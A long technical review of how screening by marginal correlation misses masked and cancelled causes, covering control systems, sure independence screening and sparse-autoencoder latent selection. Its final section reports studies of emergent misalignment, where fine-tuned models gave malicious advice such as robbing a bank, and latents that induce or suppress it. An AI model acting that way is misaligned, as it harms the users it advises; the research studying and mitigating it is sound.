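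If Xⱼ and the noise terms each have a variance of one, the correlation between Xⱼ and Xᵢ is d / √(d² + 1.25), which is 0.18 at the mildest level (d = 0.2) and about 0.045 at d = 0.05. The simulated series have 250 or 1,000 time steps. Even if every step counted as an independent case, the sample-size formula implies that a 5 percent test would detect a correlation of 0.045 only about 11 percent of the time in the shorter series and 29 percent in the longer ones. The direct effect grows as the correlation shrinks, from a coefficient between −0.1 and −0.3 at d = 0.2 to one between −0.3 and −0.5 at full cancellation.

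Stein and colleagues score each method by the number of errors in its inferred graph divided by the number of arrows in the true one, so lower is better. For delayed effects, a plain table of correlations between the series scored 0.582 on average. VARLiNGAM, which fits a regression of each variable on the past values of all the others, had the best score of the ten methods, 0.408. PCMCI, which uses tests for conditional independence, scored 0.601, slightly worse than the plain correlations.

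These scores average over all 33 violations, including measurement noise, hidden common causes and missing data, so they do not isolate the harm from unfaithfulness. The severity levels aren't comparable across violations either, because the researchers chose each violation's range separately, from a level that slightly reduced the performance of plain correlations to one that, where possible, made them no better than guessing. The scores do suggest that testing more independences offers no general protection when the assumptions behind the tests fail.

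The choice of time scale mattered more than the choice of method. When the methods could search only for delays shorter than the longest true one, VARLiNGAM's score worsened from 0.408 to 0.784 and PCMCI's from 0.601 to 0.865. Allowing delays that were too long worsened the scores much less, to 0.429 and 0.680.

The kit deliberately leaves out systems whose causal graphs have loops, including those in which missing correlations are easiest to predict.

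### Control systems

A thermostat senses the temperature of a room and adjusts the heating to keep it steady. The heating affects the temperature, but if the thermostat works well, the temperature hardly changes, and the small changes that remain have almost no correlation with the heating. The heating correlates almost perfectly with the weather outside, which the thermostat never senses.

Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues that this is typical of control systems, which include cruise control in cars and the regulation of body temperature in mammals. His basic model has four quantities. P is what the controller senses, R is the value it aims for, O is its output and D is the sum of all outside disturbances:

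dO/dt = k(R − P)

P = O + D

For the thermostat, P is the room's temperature, R the setting, O the heating and D the weather's influence. The heating keeps rising while the room is too cold and keeps falling while it is too warm. The constant k determines how fast the controller reacts.

Kennaway simulated 1,000 seconds with R constant and a disturbance that varied smoothly over about a second. The controller needed about a hundredth of a second to correct an error. It kept the fluctuations in P to about one twenty-third of those in D, and produced these correlations:

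| Pair, in terms of the thermostat | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Heating and temperature | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Weather and temperature | Yes | 0.043 |
| Weather and heating | No, only through temperature | −0.999 |

The first two correlations are indistinguishable from zero. The simulation had a million time steps, but successive steps were nearly identical. Chance correlations between unrelated signals of this kind had a standard deviation of 0.023, about the same as with 1,900 independent cases. The n in the sample-size formula therefore has to count independent cases, and recording the same system more often adds few of them.

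The correlation of −0.999 is easy to explain. Since P stays close to R, the output O has to stay close to R − D. The near-zero correlation between heating and temperature follows from a general fact about derivatives. Let x be a function of time that has a derivative ẋ, is not constant, and has the same value at the start and end of an interval from a to b. Then x and ẋ are uncorrelated over that interval:

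average of ẋ = (x(b) − x(a)) / (b − a) = 0

average of xẋ = (x(b)² − x(a)²) / (2(b − a)) = 0

covariance = average of xẋ − (average of x)(average of ẋ) = 0

The second line holds because xẋ is the derivative of x²/2. If x merely stays within fixed bounds, the averages of ẋ and xẋ approach zero as the interval grows, and so does the covariance. The result doesn't apply to an exponentially growing function, because such a function never returns to its starting value.

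When R is zero, the model's first equation becomes dO/dt = −kP. The temperature is then proportional to the derivative of the heating, so the two are uncorrelated in the long run, for any value of k and however the weather varies. The probability-zero argument does not rule out this case, because the zero correlation does not depend on an exact match between coefficients and persists when they change slightly.

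A measure that detects curved relationships would not necessarily help either. In Kennaway's example of a capacitor, the current is proportional to the voltage's rate of change. If the voltage follows a sine wave, a plot of current against voltage traces an ellipse, which mutual information would detect. If the voltage varies at random and the measurements are far apart in time, the plot is a shapeless cloud. Recovering the relationship requires measurements close enough together to show how the voltage changes.

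Holding the weather fixed would solve the thermostat problem in principle, since temperature in the model exactly equals heating plus weather, but it would require extremely good measurements. In another of Kennaway's simulations, the observer can measure disturbances that account for 90 percent of the variance in D. The correlation between P and the sum of the output and the measured disturbances is only 0.132, although it would be exactly 1 if the remaining 10 percent were included. The unmeasured part has a standard deviation of 0.318, about seven times that of P. Small gaps in the measurements matter more when the controller works better.

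Some controllers instead set the output in direct proportion to the error, so that O = k(R − P). If the setting R is constant and the measurements are exact, O is a linear function of P, and their correlation is −1. A screen that ignores the sign would rank the heating first. More heating would go with a colder room, so the sign would mislead anyone who took it for the effect of heating on temperature. In Kennaway's simulation of this design, the setting also varied, which left a correlation of only −0.041 between output and temperature. Whether the screen misses a regulated cause therefore depends on how the controller works and on what else varies.

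A thermostat produces both kinds of cause that the screen misses. In the terms used for the pill and the drug, the heating is a masked cause of the room's temperature and the weather is a cancelled one. Turning up the heating with the thermostat disconnected would warm the room, but in the data the weather offsets the heating's effect. When the weather gets colder, a working thermostat increases the heating and the temperature ends up where it was, so an experiment on the weather alone would find almost no lasting effect.

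An experimenter can be misled in the same way. Kennaway describes putting a candle next to a room thermostat. The warmth makes the thermostat turn down the heating, so the rest of the room gets colder. Someone who didn't know about the thermostat might look for how the furnace could sense the candle.

These results are about equations. Kennaway left open how far the problem affects large real data sets, such as measurements of gene activity or brain scans. The simulated controllers do not show how many variables in such data are tightly controlled.

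### Is cancellation a coincidence?

Philosophers had already questioned the probability-zero argument because some cancellations are deliberate. Nancy Cartwright in 1999 and Kevin Hoover in 2001 pointed to policymakers who want two effects to offset each other. In Steel's example, a city improves its roads. People drive faster on them, which would cause more fatal accidents, so the city hires police to enforce the speed limit, but for budgetary reasons only enough to keep deaths from rising. Road improvements and deaths are then uncorrelated by design. Holly Andersen made a similar argument about living things in 2013. Running heats the body but also causes sweating, which cools it, and evolution has made the two roughly balance.

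Steel defended faithfulness against the policy example. Cancellation is guaranteed only if the city can push the coefficients towards the values it wants and nothing else varies them at random. Real policies seldom meet the second condition exactly. But as Weinberger observes, coefficients that vary randomly can still come close enough to cancelling that the correlation is very small. Steel's defence is therefore much stronger against exact cancellation than against the near-cancellation that matters for screening.

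In his own reply, Weinberger asks what it means to say that the coefficients of a causal model probably cancel, given that they are constants. He answers that a coefficient that could have been different depends on a further variable, which a larger model would include. The effect of road improvements on speeding, for instance, depends on the number of police. If two coefficients match for a reason, the variables they depend on must be related. In the city's case, these variables have a common cause, because what the planners know about accidents influences how many officers they hire. In the case of sweating, survival links them. Animals whose sweating did not balance their body heat died out, so biologists observe only those in which the two effects match.

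The usual rules of causal modelling already require researchers to include common causes and to avoid studying only a selected group. In the larger model, according to Weinberger, faithfulness fails only if the paths cancel for every value of the added variables. If the city might have hired no extra police, road improvements and deaths are correlated across all the possible decisions, so faithfulness holds.

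This is a good defence of faithfulness as an assumption about complete models, but it doesn't help a screen much, because a screen has to use the data available. If every city in a data set hired police in the same way, the correlation is missing from that data set, and the screen will miss the cause even if a larger model would contain the correlation. The reply is more useful as advice on which data to collect. A screen is more likely to identify the roads as a cause if the data include cities that did nothing about speeding.

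Weinberger (2023) concedes more in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, where he now argues that self-regulating systems do violate faithfulness, that such violations are widespread, and that they should not be pictured as two cancelling paths. His example is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two balls on hinged arms spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down again.

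Suppose the workload changes briefly at step 0 and the engine has recovered by step 100. A chain of causes leads from the workload at step 0 to the speed at step 100, but the two are uncorrelated. There is no second path with an equal and opposite coefficient, so an argument about how rarely coefficients match does not apply.

Weinberger nevertheless thinks causal inference is safe if researchers use a model suited to their time scale. A model of how the engine first responds to a brief change in workload should include the effect on speed, and over that period workload and speed are correlated. A model of the engine's long-run behaviour should omit this effect because it doesn't last. The long-run model does include the effect of a lasting change in workload, which alters the long-run speed. Similarly, he writes that turning on an oven is not a cause of the long-run temperature in a room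 with a thermostat.

This seems right for disturbances. If a researcher wants to know what determines the room's temperature over a month, a screen loses nothing by dropping cancelled causes such as the oven or a cold afternoon. But the heating is a cause of the temperature at long time scales as well as short ones, because if it broke down in winter, the room would stay cold until it was repaired. Under the integrating controller, its correlation with temperature is zero at both time scales, so the screen misses this masked cause whichever one the researcher chooses.

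## Feature selection by marginal correlation

Geneticists ranked genes individually by their association with a disease for years before anyone proved when such a ranking keeps the genes that matter. Fan and Lv (2008) proved this for linear models in *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space* and named the procedure *sure independence screening*. Much of the later work addresses cases where the theorem's conditions fail.

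The model has n cases, p predictors and an outcome:

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₚXₚ + noise

Most of the coefficients are zero, and a predictor is *important* if its coefficient is nonzero. If Y influences none of the predictors and no hidden variable influences both a predictor and Y, each coefficient is a direct effect. A variable that affects Y only through other predictors has a coefficient of zero, so statisticians do not count screening it out as an error, though someone looking for total effects would.

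The procedure has four steps:

1. Rescale each predictor to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
2. Multiply each predictor by Y, case by case, and add up the products. The sum is proportional to the predictor's marginal correlation with Y.
3. Rank the predictors by the absolute size of this sum and keep the top d, for instance n − 1 or n/log n. With 200 cases, that means 199 or 37 predictors.
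4. Choose among the survivors with a slower method that considers them jointly, such as the *lasso*, a regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero.

The first three steps need only about n × p multiplications. When Y is a label with two equally common values, the ranking matches a ranking by the two-sample t-statistic, the usual measure of a difference between two averages.

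The screen works well in favourable conditions. One of Fan and Lv's simulations had 800 cases and 20,000 independent predictors, of which 18 were important. They could safely cut the pool to about 500 predictors.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem says that the survivors include every important variable with a probability that approaches one as the sample grows, even if the number of predictors grows exponentially with a power of n. It depends on two inequalities that must hold for every important variable, with positive constants c₂ and c₃:

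|βᵢ| ≥ c₂/n^κ

|Cov(Y/βᵢ, Xᵢ)| ≥ c₃

Multiplying the two bounds gives |Cov(Y, Xᵢ)| ≥ c₂c₃/n^κ. The exponent κ has to be below one half, because sampling errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n and would otherwise swamp the signal. If the coefficients don't shrink as the sample grows, κ is zero and the covariance has to stay at least a fixed distance from zero. Fan and Lv acknowledge that this condition excludes variables that matter jointly but have no marginal correlation, so the theorem assumes that there are no masked causes.

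This is close to strong faithfulness, except that screening needs only one correlation per important variable to meet the minimum. *Variable screening with multiple studies* (Ma, Ren and Tseng, 2017) explains the connection using *partial faithfulness*, an assumption that Peter Bühlmann and colleagues introduced in 2010. Under this assumption, if a predictor has zero correlation with Y after adjustment for some set of other predictors, its coefficient is zero. Marginal screening is the case in which that set is empty.

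Bühlmann and colleagues showed that partial faithfulness holds with probability one if no predictor is an exact linear combination of the others and the nonzero coefficients come from a continuous distribution. This is the probability-zero argument again, so it does not cover correlations that are small but nonzero. Ma and colleagues note that a real sample requires signals on the order of √(log p/n) or larger, which is about 0.1 for 10,000 candidates (p) and 1,000 cases (n).

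A cause also has to outrank the irrelevant predictors, so the theorem limits how strongly the predictors may correlate with one another. Ahmed and Bajwa (2017), in *ExSIS*, derive a more general condition that assumes nothing about the predictors' distribution. For each predictor, they sum the coefficients of the other important variables, each multiplied by its correlation with that predictor. The screen is safe if the smallest important coefficient is more than twice the largest of these sums, plus an allowance for noise. No known efficient procedure can verify this for a given data set, and the condition depends on the coefficients the researcher is trying to find.

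### The largest coefficient and no correlation

Barut, Fan and Verhasselt (2012), in *Conditional Sure Independence Screening*, give an example in which the screen drops the strongest variable. There are 2,000 predictors, each with a variance of one and a correlation of 0.5 with every other. Six of them matter:

Y = 3(X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄ + X₅) − 7.5X₆ + noise

The covariances follow directly:

Cov(Y, X₁) = 3 + 4 × 3 × 0.5 − 7.5 × 0.5 = 5.25

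Cov(Y, X₆) = 5 × 3 × 0.5 − 7.5 = 0

Cov(Y, X₇) = 5 × 3 × 0.5 − 7.5 × 0.5 = 3.75

X₇ stands for any of the 1,994 irrelevant predictors. With a noise variance of one, Y has a variance of 79.75, which gives the correlations in the table. We use the last column later, when we discuss remedies.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Covariance with Y | Correlation with Y | Covariance with Y after adjusting for X₁ |
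|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₂ to X₅ | 3 | 5.25 | 0.59 | 2.625 |
| X₆ | −7.5 | 0 | 0 | −2.625 |
| Any irrelevant predictor | 0 | 3.75 | 0.42 | 1.125 |

X₆ has by far the largest coefficient, yet every irrelevant predictor ranks above it by marginal correlation. Whether X₆ is a masked or a cancelled cause depends on why the predictors are correlated. If they all share a common cause, X₆ is masked, and raising it alone by one unit lowers Y by 7.5. If raising X₆ by one unit also raises each of the other five by 0.5, its direct and indirect effects cancel, and Y has no net change.

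In simulations with 100 cases, Barut and colleagues measured how long a list must be to contain all the causes. The median was 1,995 candidates, which is the whole pool apart from X₁ to X₅, so X₆ typically ranked last.

Fan and Lv had already tried a similar design with four important variables, one of them uncorrelated with Y. They simulated 200 data sets at each sample size of 20, 50 and 70 cases, and kept one predictor fewer than the number of cases. With 1,000 predictors, the screen missed at least one important variable in all 600 data sets. With 100 predictors and 70 cases, it kept all four in 74 percent of runs, but that is little better than chance, since a list of 69 includes most of the 100 predictors.

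The results for the larger pool are worse than chance because the hidden variable has a correlation of 0.71 with every irrelevant predictor. If it happens to correlate with Y in a particular sample, the irrelevant predictors partly share that correlation and add chance correlations of their own. With hundreds of them, many will rank above the hidden variable.

In the first example in Dutta and Roy's *A note on marginal correlation based screening* (2017), an important variable has zero covariance with Y, and the screen keeps half of the predictors. The screen lost the variable in 44 to 62 percent of runs, about as often as a random choice of half the predictors would. At 1,000 cases, the stricter cutoff of n/log n would keep 144 of the 2,000 predictors, and a random choice of that many would lose the variable about 93 percent of the time.

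In the second example, no covariance is zero. Four important variables each have a covariance of 1 with Y, but the irrelevant predictors each have a covariance of 4. With 1,000 cases and 2,000 predictors, the screen again kept half the pool, but it lost each of the four in 96 or 97 percent of runs. This is an extreme case because the correlations are tiny, about 0.02 for the four and 0.08 for the irrelevant predictors. Still, it shows that a ranking can be much worse than a random draw when irrelevant candidates share a source of correlation with the outcome.

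### Screening again after adjustment

The last column of the table shows that once X₁ is in the model, X₆ has a covariance of −2.625 with what remains of Y. In magnitude, this is as large as the covariance of the other causes and more than twice that of the irrelevant predictors. *Iterative* screening uses this remaining covariance to find variables like X₆. Fan and Lv select a few variables, regress Y on them, and treat the residuals, the part of Y the regression leaves unexplained, as a new outcome for the remaining candidates. They repeat this until the list is long enough. In the simulations where plain screening missed at least one important variable in every run, the iterative version always kept all of them.

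Fan, Samworth and Wu (2008), in *Ultrahigh dimensional variable selection*, extended the method to outcomes such as yes-or-no diagnoses, for which residuals are harder to define. They score each remaining candidate by how much it improves a model that already contains the selected variables. After each round they refit the whole model, which can remove variables selected earlier. This helps because an irrelevant variable that correlates with a real cause may be selected early and become unnecessary once that cause is added.

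Neither of these two papers gives a guarantee for iterative screening comparable to the original theorem, and Fan and Lv left open how far iteration relaxes the conditions. The first round has to find something useful, since a hidden variable emerges only after its partners are in the model. The result also depends on the selection method used in each round. In *Variable Screening via Conditional Martingale Difference Divergence*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) consider this a source of instability. The perfect scores came from data with very little noise. In the four-variable design, the predictors contributed 37.5 times as much variance as the noise.

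Chang and Chen (2025), in *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings*, reran these designs with noisier data, in which the variance explained by the predictors was at most 6 times the noise variance. They compared marginal correlation with scores that take the other predictors into account. One of these averages how much a predictor improves the fit across all possible smaller models. Computing it exactly for p predictors requires fitting 2ᵖ − 1 models, so it is practical only up to about ten predictors. Another score, which needs less computation, replaces the predictors with uncorrelated versions as close as possible to the originals and ranks those by their correlation with Y.

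If the true covariances were known, this faster score would solve the six-predictor example. The uncorrelated version of X₆ has a covariance of −5.19 with Y, compared with 2.24 for each of the other causes and 0.12 for each irrelevant predictor, so X₆ would rank first. But 100 cases are far too few to estimate the correlations among 2,000 predictors. In Chang and Chen's simulations with 100 cases, the new scores clearly beat marginal correlation with 10 predictors. They still did better with 1,000 predictors, but none reliably recovered all the important variables.

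*Conditional* screening starts from variables that researchers already know to be relevant. Barut and colleagues put these into the model and score every other candidate by its coefficient when it is added. When they started from X₁ to X₅, X₆ moved from last place to first. Even starting from five irrelevant predictors helped, because all the predictors in that example share a common source of variation, and adjusting for any few of them removes much of it. By my calculation, X₆'s covariance with the response after this adjustment is −3.125, while that of each remaining irrelevant predictor is 0.625.

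A poor starting set can also do harm.

In another of their simulations, six of 10,000 predictors influenced a yes-or-no outcome, and there were 400 cases. When the predictors were uncorrelated, plain screening needed a median list of 24 to include all six. Conditioning on two of the six reduced this to 8 further candidates, but conditioning on four randomly chosen irrelevant predictors raised it to 309. When 2,000 of the predictors had correlations of 0.2 with one another, even the random set shortened the list, from 1,606 to 777. Barut and colleagues conclude that conditioning was better in all cases, but the random set made screening worse when the predictors were uncorrelated.

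Adjustment also introduces errors. If X affects Y only through M, X contributes nothing once M is in the model, so a search for total effects misses X. If the starting set contains a common effect of X and Y, adjusting for it can make an unrelated X look important.

A model can predict accurately even if the screen has dropped something relevant. Fan and Lv screened 7,129 genes to tell two types of leukaemia apart. They ended up with 16 genes and misclassified one of 34 test patients. Barut and colleagues started from two genes known to be informative and used conditional screening to add a third, TCRD, which earlier studies of these data had not identified. Their three-gene model also misclassified one patient. They suspect that one of the two starting genes had masked the information in TCRD.

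Combining several studies helps detect weak signals but can make masking worse. Ma and colleagues first test each gene's correlation in each study, then pool the studies in which the correlation was not significant and test again. In three breast cancer data sets, their method selected six genes that another method missed. That other method ranked genes by their weakest correlation and kept the top 49, and it placed these six between 91st and 164th. However, Ma and colleagues' method assumes partial faithfulness, so it treats a zero correlation in any one study as proof that the gene is irrelevant. A gene with strong correlations in four studies and a masked one in the fifth would fail the second test, which would use only the fifth study.

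### Causes that work only in pairs

None of these linear methods can find two coins, X and Z, when Y depends on whether they differ, a relationship known as exclusive-or. If noise flips Y one time in ten, the coins together provide 0.53 bits of information about Y, but each alone provides none, so iterative screening has nothing to select in its first round. Adding Z to a linear model by hand doesn't help either, because the coefficient of X stays zero until the model includes a term for the combination.

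The exact balance is fragile. If X equals 1 only 45 percent of the time, Z has a correlation of 0.08 with Y. But X stays uncorrelated with Y as long as Z equals 1 half the time, so a screen could find one cause and miss the other.

A product of two continuous variables is a milder case. Fang and colleagues consider Y = X₁X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are independent and X₂ has a mean of zero. The average of Y is the same at every value of X₁, so any score based on averages misses X₁. But the spread of Y grows with the absolute value of X₁, and a general measure of dependence can detect that. Their own score measures how much X₁ improves the prediction of Y's average when X₂ is known, so it again requires a suitable conditioning set.

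Marx and colleagues propose a weaker form of faithfulness that allows for such pairs. Ordinary faithfulness implies that two variables joined by an arrow are dependent whatever other variables are held fixed. Their assumption, *2-adjacency faithfulness*, allows an exception when there is a third variable such that each pair among the three is dependent given the remaining one, whatever else is held fixed. The third variable must come from the first one's *Markov blanket*, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The coins qualify for this exception because any two of X, Y and Z are dependent once the third is known.

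To use the assumption, they modify an existing algorithm called Grow and Shrink, which finds the Markov blanket of a target:

1. Start with an empty set S.
2. Add a candidate to S if the target depends on it given S, or given S and any one further candidate.
3. When nothing more qualifies, remove each member of S that is independent of the target given the rest.

For the coins, the algorithm adds X because Y depends on X given Z, and then adds Z because Y depends on Z given X. The last step keeps both. Marx and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the correct blanket under 2-adjacency faithfulness, the causal Markov condition and one more assumption about common effects, if the independence tests all give correct results.

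The blanket does not show which variables are causes. With only the coins and Y, any of the three could be the common effect of the other two. A fourth variable can identify the common effect if it also influences Y. Suppose that, apart from noise, Y can be 1 only when a switch W is on. Then W correlates with Y but not with either coin, and it becomes dependent on each coin once Y and the other coin are known. This pattern identifies Y as the common effect. If W influences one of the coins instead of Y, the ambiguity remains. The assumption also covers some cancelling paths through four variables, but it cannot resolve the three-variable pill example. It also does not cover an outcome that depends on whether the number of heads among three coins is odd, because no pair of coins then gives any information about the outcome.

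Searching through pairs takes a lot of computation. A pool of 10,000 candidates contains about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples, and OpenAI's pool of 2.1 million latents contains 2.2 trillion pairs. The required sample grows much less. Correcting for 50 million tests instead of 10,000 raises the significance cutoff from 4.56 to 6.11 standard deviations, which increases the required sample by only about two-thirds for an effect of the same size. Testing only pairs whose members have both passed a one-at-a-time screen would reduce the computation, but it would drop the coins again.

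### Risk factors and preselected genes

Epidemiologists often test each possible risk factor for a disease separately and put only the significant ones into a joint model. Guo-Wen Sun, Thomas Shook and Gregory Kay criticised this habit in 1996, using invented and real data to show that a factor can be insignificant alone but significant once the model controls properly for a confounder, a variable that influences both the factor and the disease.

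Suppose a habit doubles the risk of a disease, from 5 to 10 percent in young people and from 25 to 50 percent in old people, and is more common among the young. Among 2,000 people with the habit, 1,600 of them young, there are 160 + 200 = 360 cases of the disease. Among 2,000 people without it, 700 of them young, there are 35 + 325 = 360 cases. The rate is 18 percent in both groups, so the screen drops the habit before anyone adjusts for age. Raising the significance level from 5 to 25 percent does little to prevent this, because the screen still drops a factor with no marginal association about three times in four.

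Some methods for finding causes also begin with a screen. Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced *invariant causal prediction* in 2016 and applied it to yeast genes. The method compares data from different environments, such as normal yeast and strains with a gene deleted. For each set of candidate causes, it tests whether the relationship between the set and the target stays the same across environments, as it should for the complete set of direct causes. It reports only the candidates found in every set that passes.

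Ten candidate genes form 1,024 possible sets, and each additional gene doubles that number, so testing every set is impossible with several thousand genes. Researchers therefore preselect a few genes per target, typically with the lasso or with boosting, which builds a model by adding small improvements one at a time. These methods consider predictors jointly, so they are more likely than marginal correlation to find masked causes. They can still fail when there are few cases. In Fan and Lv's design with 1,000 predictors, the lasso also missed at least one important variable in each of the 600 data sets.

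Dropping a direct cause during preselection does more damage here than in an ordinary two-step search. The method is meant to guarantee, with a chosen probability such as 95 percent, that everything it reports is a real direct cause. The proof requires the complete set of direct causes to be among the sets tested. If one cause is missing, the method may find no set that passes and report nothing, or it may accept a set that contains another gene in place of the missing one and report a false cause.

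### Large weights without causation

Joint models can rescue masked causes, but a large weight in such a model does not show that a variable is a cause. Stefan Haufe and colleagues made this point in 2014 about models that read mental states from brain recordings. Suppose one sensor records a signal s plus interference d, and a second sensor records only the interference:

X₁ = s + d

X₂ = d

The best linear estimate of s is X₁ − X₂, which recovers it exactly. X₂ contains no information about s and has no influence on it, but its weight of −1 is as large in magnitude as that of X₁ because subtracting X₂ removes the noise in X₁.

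Haufe and colleagues recommend converting the weights into a pattern that shows how strongly each sensor varies with the estimated signal. This correctly gives X₂ a value of zero, since d is unrelated to s. But the pattern is a marginal covariance, so it would also give zero to X₆ in the six-predictor example, where X₆ has a large negative weight and may be a real cause. An intervention can distinguish the two cases, which neither the weight nor the covariance can do, because changing the second sensor's reading does not change s, while changing a masked cause changes the outcome.

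## Choosing sparse autoencoder features to steer

Researchers can tell a masked cause from a correlate in a language model by steering the model with one latent and reading what it writes. But there are millions of latents, so they still have to screen first. OpenAI's study of *emergent misalignment*, the broad bad behaviour that follows narrow bad training, is a useful test of such a screen because OpenAI later went back to some latents that its first ranking had dropped.

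### From 2.1 million latents to ten

For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on wrong answers in a single domain or on insecure code. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The researchers measured such behaviour with 44 prompts and a grading model, which counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Their search, which cut 2.1 million latents to 1,000 and then to 10, worked as follows:

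1. Average each latent's rise in activation over the tokens of the 44 prompts and over nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000.
2. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of these at a fixed strength, 0.4 times the typical size of the activations in that layer, and keep the 40 that produce the most misalignment.
3. For each of the 40, find the highest strength that leaves no more than 10 percent of answers incoherent, and keep the 10 latents that work best at that strength.

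The strongest latent, number 10 in the ranking, responds to quotes from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The average rise in its activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. Its activation rose even when only 5 percent of the training data was bad and the 44 prompts did not yet reveal any misbehaviour. Steering the original model towards it also reduced prediction error on the bad advice, which helps explain why training would increase its activation.

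The study therefore showed that single latents can increase and decrease this behaviour. It used the same 44 prompts for the ranking and the steering tests, so the measured effects of the ten selected latents are probably somewhat inflated.

The ten winners' ranks are evidence that the screen is useful. Four were in the first 100, five in the next 400 and one in the last 500, so the yield fell as the rise in activation got smaller. But about 2,099,000 latents lay below the cutoff. If one in 10,000 of those could steer the model as strongly as the ten winners, the screen missed about 210.

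The ranking also depends on the prompts. In an appendix, the researchers ranked the latents again using 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent fell from 10th to 58th place, and the three main sarcasm latents stayed in the top 100. Two of the ten, which the researchers had labelled "conflict in fiction" and "first person narrative", dropped out of the top 1,000, so someone who had only the training data would never have steered with them.

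### Latents that fell, stayed level or needed partners

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported steering tests on the 1,000 latents that had fallen most. Adding some of them back to the misaligned models restored good behaviour. The strongest had fallen the most of all, so it came last out of 2.1 million in the original ranking, which ran from the largest rise to the largest fall. With it added, misalignment and incoherence were both below 1 percent in every misaligned model, whereas all the other re-aligning latents increased incoherence. This latent is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a conversation, and OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" latent.

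The table counts the ten strongest latents in each direction by their distance from their end of the ranking.

| Place, counted from the relevant end | Ten strongest among those that rose | Ten strongest among those that fell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 4 | 3 |
| 101 to 500 | 5 | 4 |
| 501 to 1,000 | 1 | 3 |

Among the latents that fell, the yield hardly declines before the cutoff at 1,000. Two of the ten strongest ranked 860th and 950th, so there are probably others of similar strength beyond the cutoff.

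The assistant persona latent had a strong negative association with misalignment that was neither masked nor cancelled, so a ranking by absolute change would have put it near the top. The steering test could have missed some of the other latents, though, because OpenAI first tested whether latents could make the original model misbehave. Many of the best re-aligning latents could barely do this, even when the researchers subtracted them. OpenAI interprets them as protective features. A test for protective features has to start from a model that already misbehaves.

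A latent can also matter when its average activation doesn't change. Fine-tuning changed the layers after the autoencoder as well as those before it, so later layers could have begun to respond to a latent that previously had no effect on them. A latent that rises by 1 on half of the prompts and falls by 1 on the other half also has an average change of zero, like the predators whose effect changes sign between phases. Averaging over nine models creates a similar problem, because a latent that rises in only one of them gets a ninth of the score it has in that model.

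Combinations of latents are even harder to find. Suppose two latents are each active on half of the prompts, never together before fine-tuning and always together after it. The share of prompts on which both are active rises from zero to a half, but neither latent's average activation changes. The ranking therefore drops both, even if the behaviour needs them together. Steering with either one alone might also have no visible effect.

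### A pool that includes both rises and falls

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) corrected the one-sided ranking in *BLOCK-EM*. They used a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents. After fine-tuning the model on bad financial advice, they put the 250 latents that rose most and the 250 that fell most into the pool.

They tested each latent in two ways. For *induction*, they steered the original model in the direction the latent had moved during fine-tuning. For *repair*, they steered the misaligned model in the opposite direction. The score adds the two effects:

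score = (increase in the original model's misalignment) + (decrease in the misaligned model's misalignment)

They took the 40 best latents from each side, adjusted the steering strength for each under the same 10 percent limit on incoherence, and kept 20. The set in their main experiments contains only latents with some effect in both tests, so this step would still have excluded a purely protective latent.

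Ustaomeroglu and Qu then checked the selection without steering. They repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that applied whenever a selected latent moved past its original level in the harmful direction. On 29 prompts not used in the selection, a moderate penalty reduced misalignment from 40 to 21 percent. A much stronger penalty reduced it to 2.8 percent but made 12 percent of the answers incoherent. Penalising only the latents that had risen, or only those that had fallen, worked less well than penalising both.

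The same method allows a direct comparison of the two steps. Penalising 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment. Penalising the 20 with the largest changes in activation reduced it partly, and penalising the 20 that had also passed the steering tests reduced it much more. A change in activation therefore helps identify latents that drive the behaviour, but many of the top-ranked latents do not drive it.

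Ustaomeroglu and Qu also found a group effect. As they increased the number of penalised latents from 1 to 20, misalignment dropped sharply at around 13. The three latents that took the set from 10 to 13 had only a weak effect when penalised alone, so scores for single latents could not have predicted the drop.

With more rounds of training, misalignment came back even though the penalised latents stayed near their original levels. Rerunning the selection on this model produced 20 latents with scores averaging 14 percent, compared with 24 percent for the first set. Penalising a combined set of 100 latents kept misalignment lower. The first screen may have missed the additional latents, or prolonged training under the penalty may have given them a role they did not have before. The combined set was also five times as large, and larger sets generally worked better.

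### Reading the input and changing the output

A latent's activation and its effect are different things, and including both ends of the ranking does not solve this problem. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured the two separately. They began with the *logit lens*, which multiplies a latent's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into token predictions. This gives a list L of the 20 tokens that the direction favours most.

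The *input score* is the share of the tokens which most strongly activate the latent that are also in L. The *output score* measures whether amplifying the latent makes the tokens in L more likely. After the neutral opening "In my experience," the model assigns every token in its vocabulary V a probability. Let p be the probability of the highest-ranked token from L and r its rank:

P = (1 − r/|V|) p

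output score = P with the latent amplified − P without

In the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, early layers contained mostly latents with high input scores, and late layers contained mostly latents with high output scores. Few latents had both. One latent in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 for forms of the word "primary" and an output score near zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81 for "hair", and steering with it produced coherent sentences about hair. Someone choosing latents by the words that activate them would have preferred the layer 8 latent.

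Discarding latents with low output scores made steering more successful. At the strictest threshold, the average number of intended tokens in a short generated text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Discarding the same number of latents at random did not help. Part of the gain came from the filter favouring late layers, but it also helped within those layers, where the average started at about 0.8.

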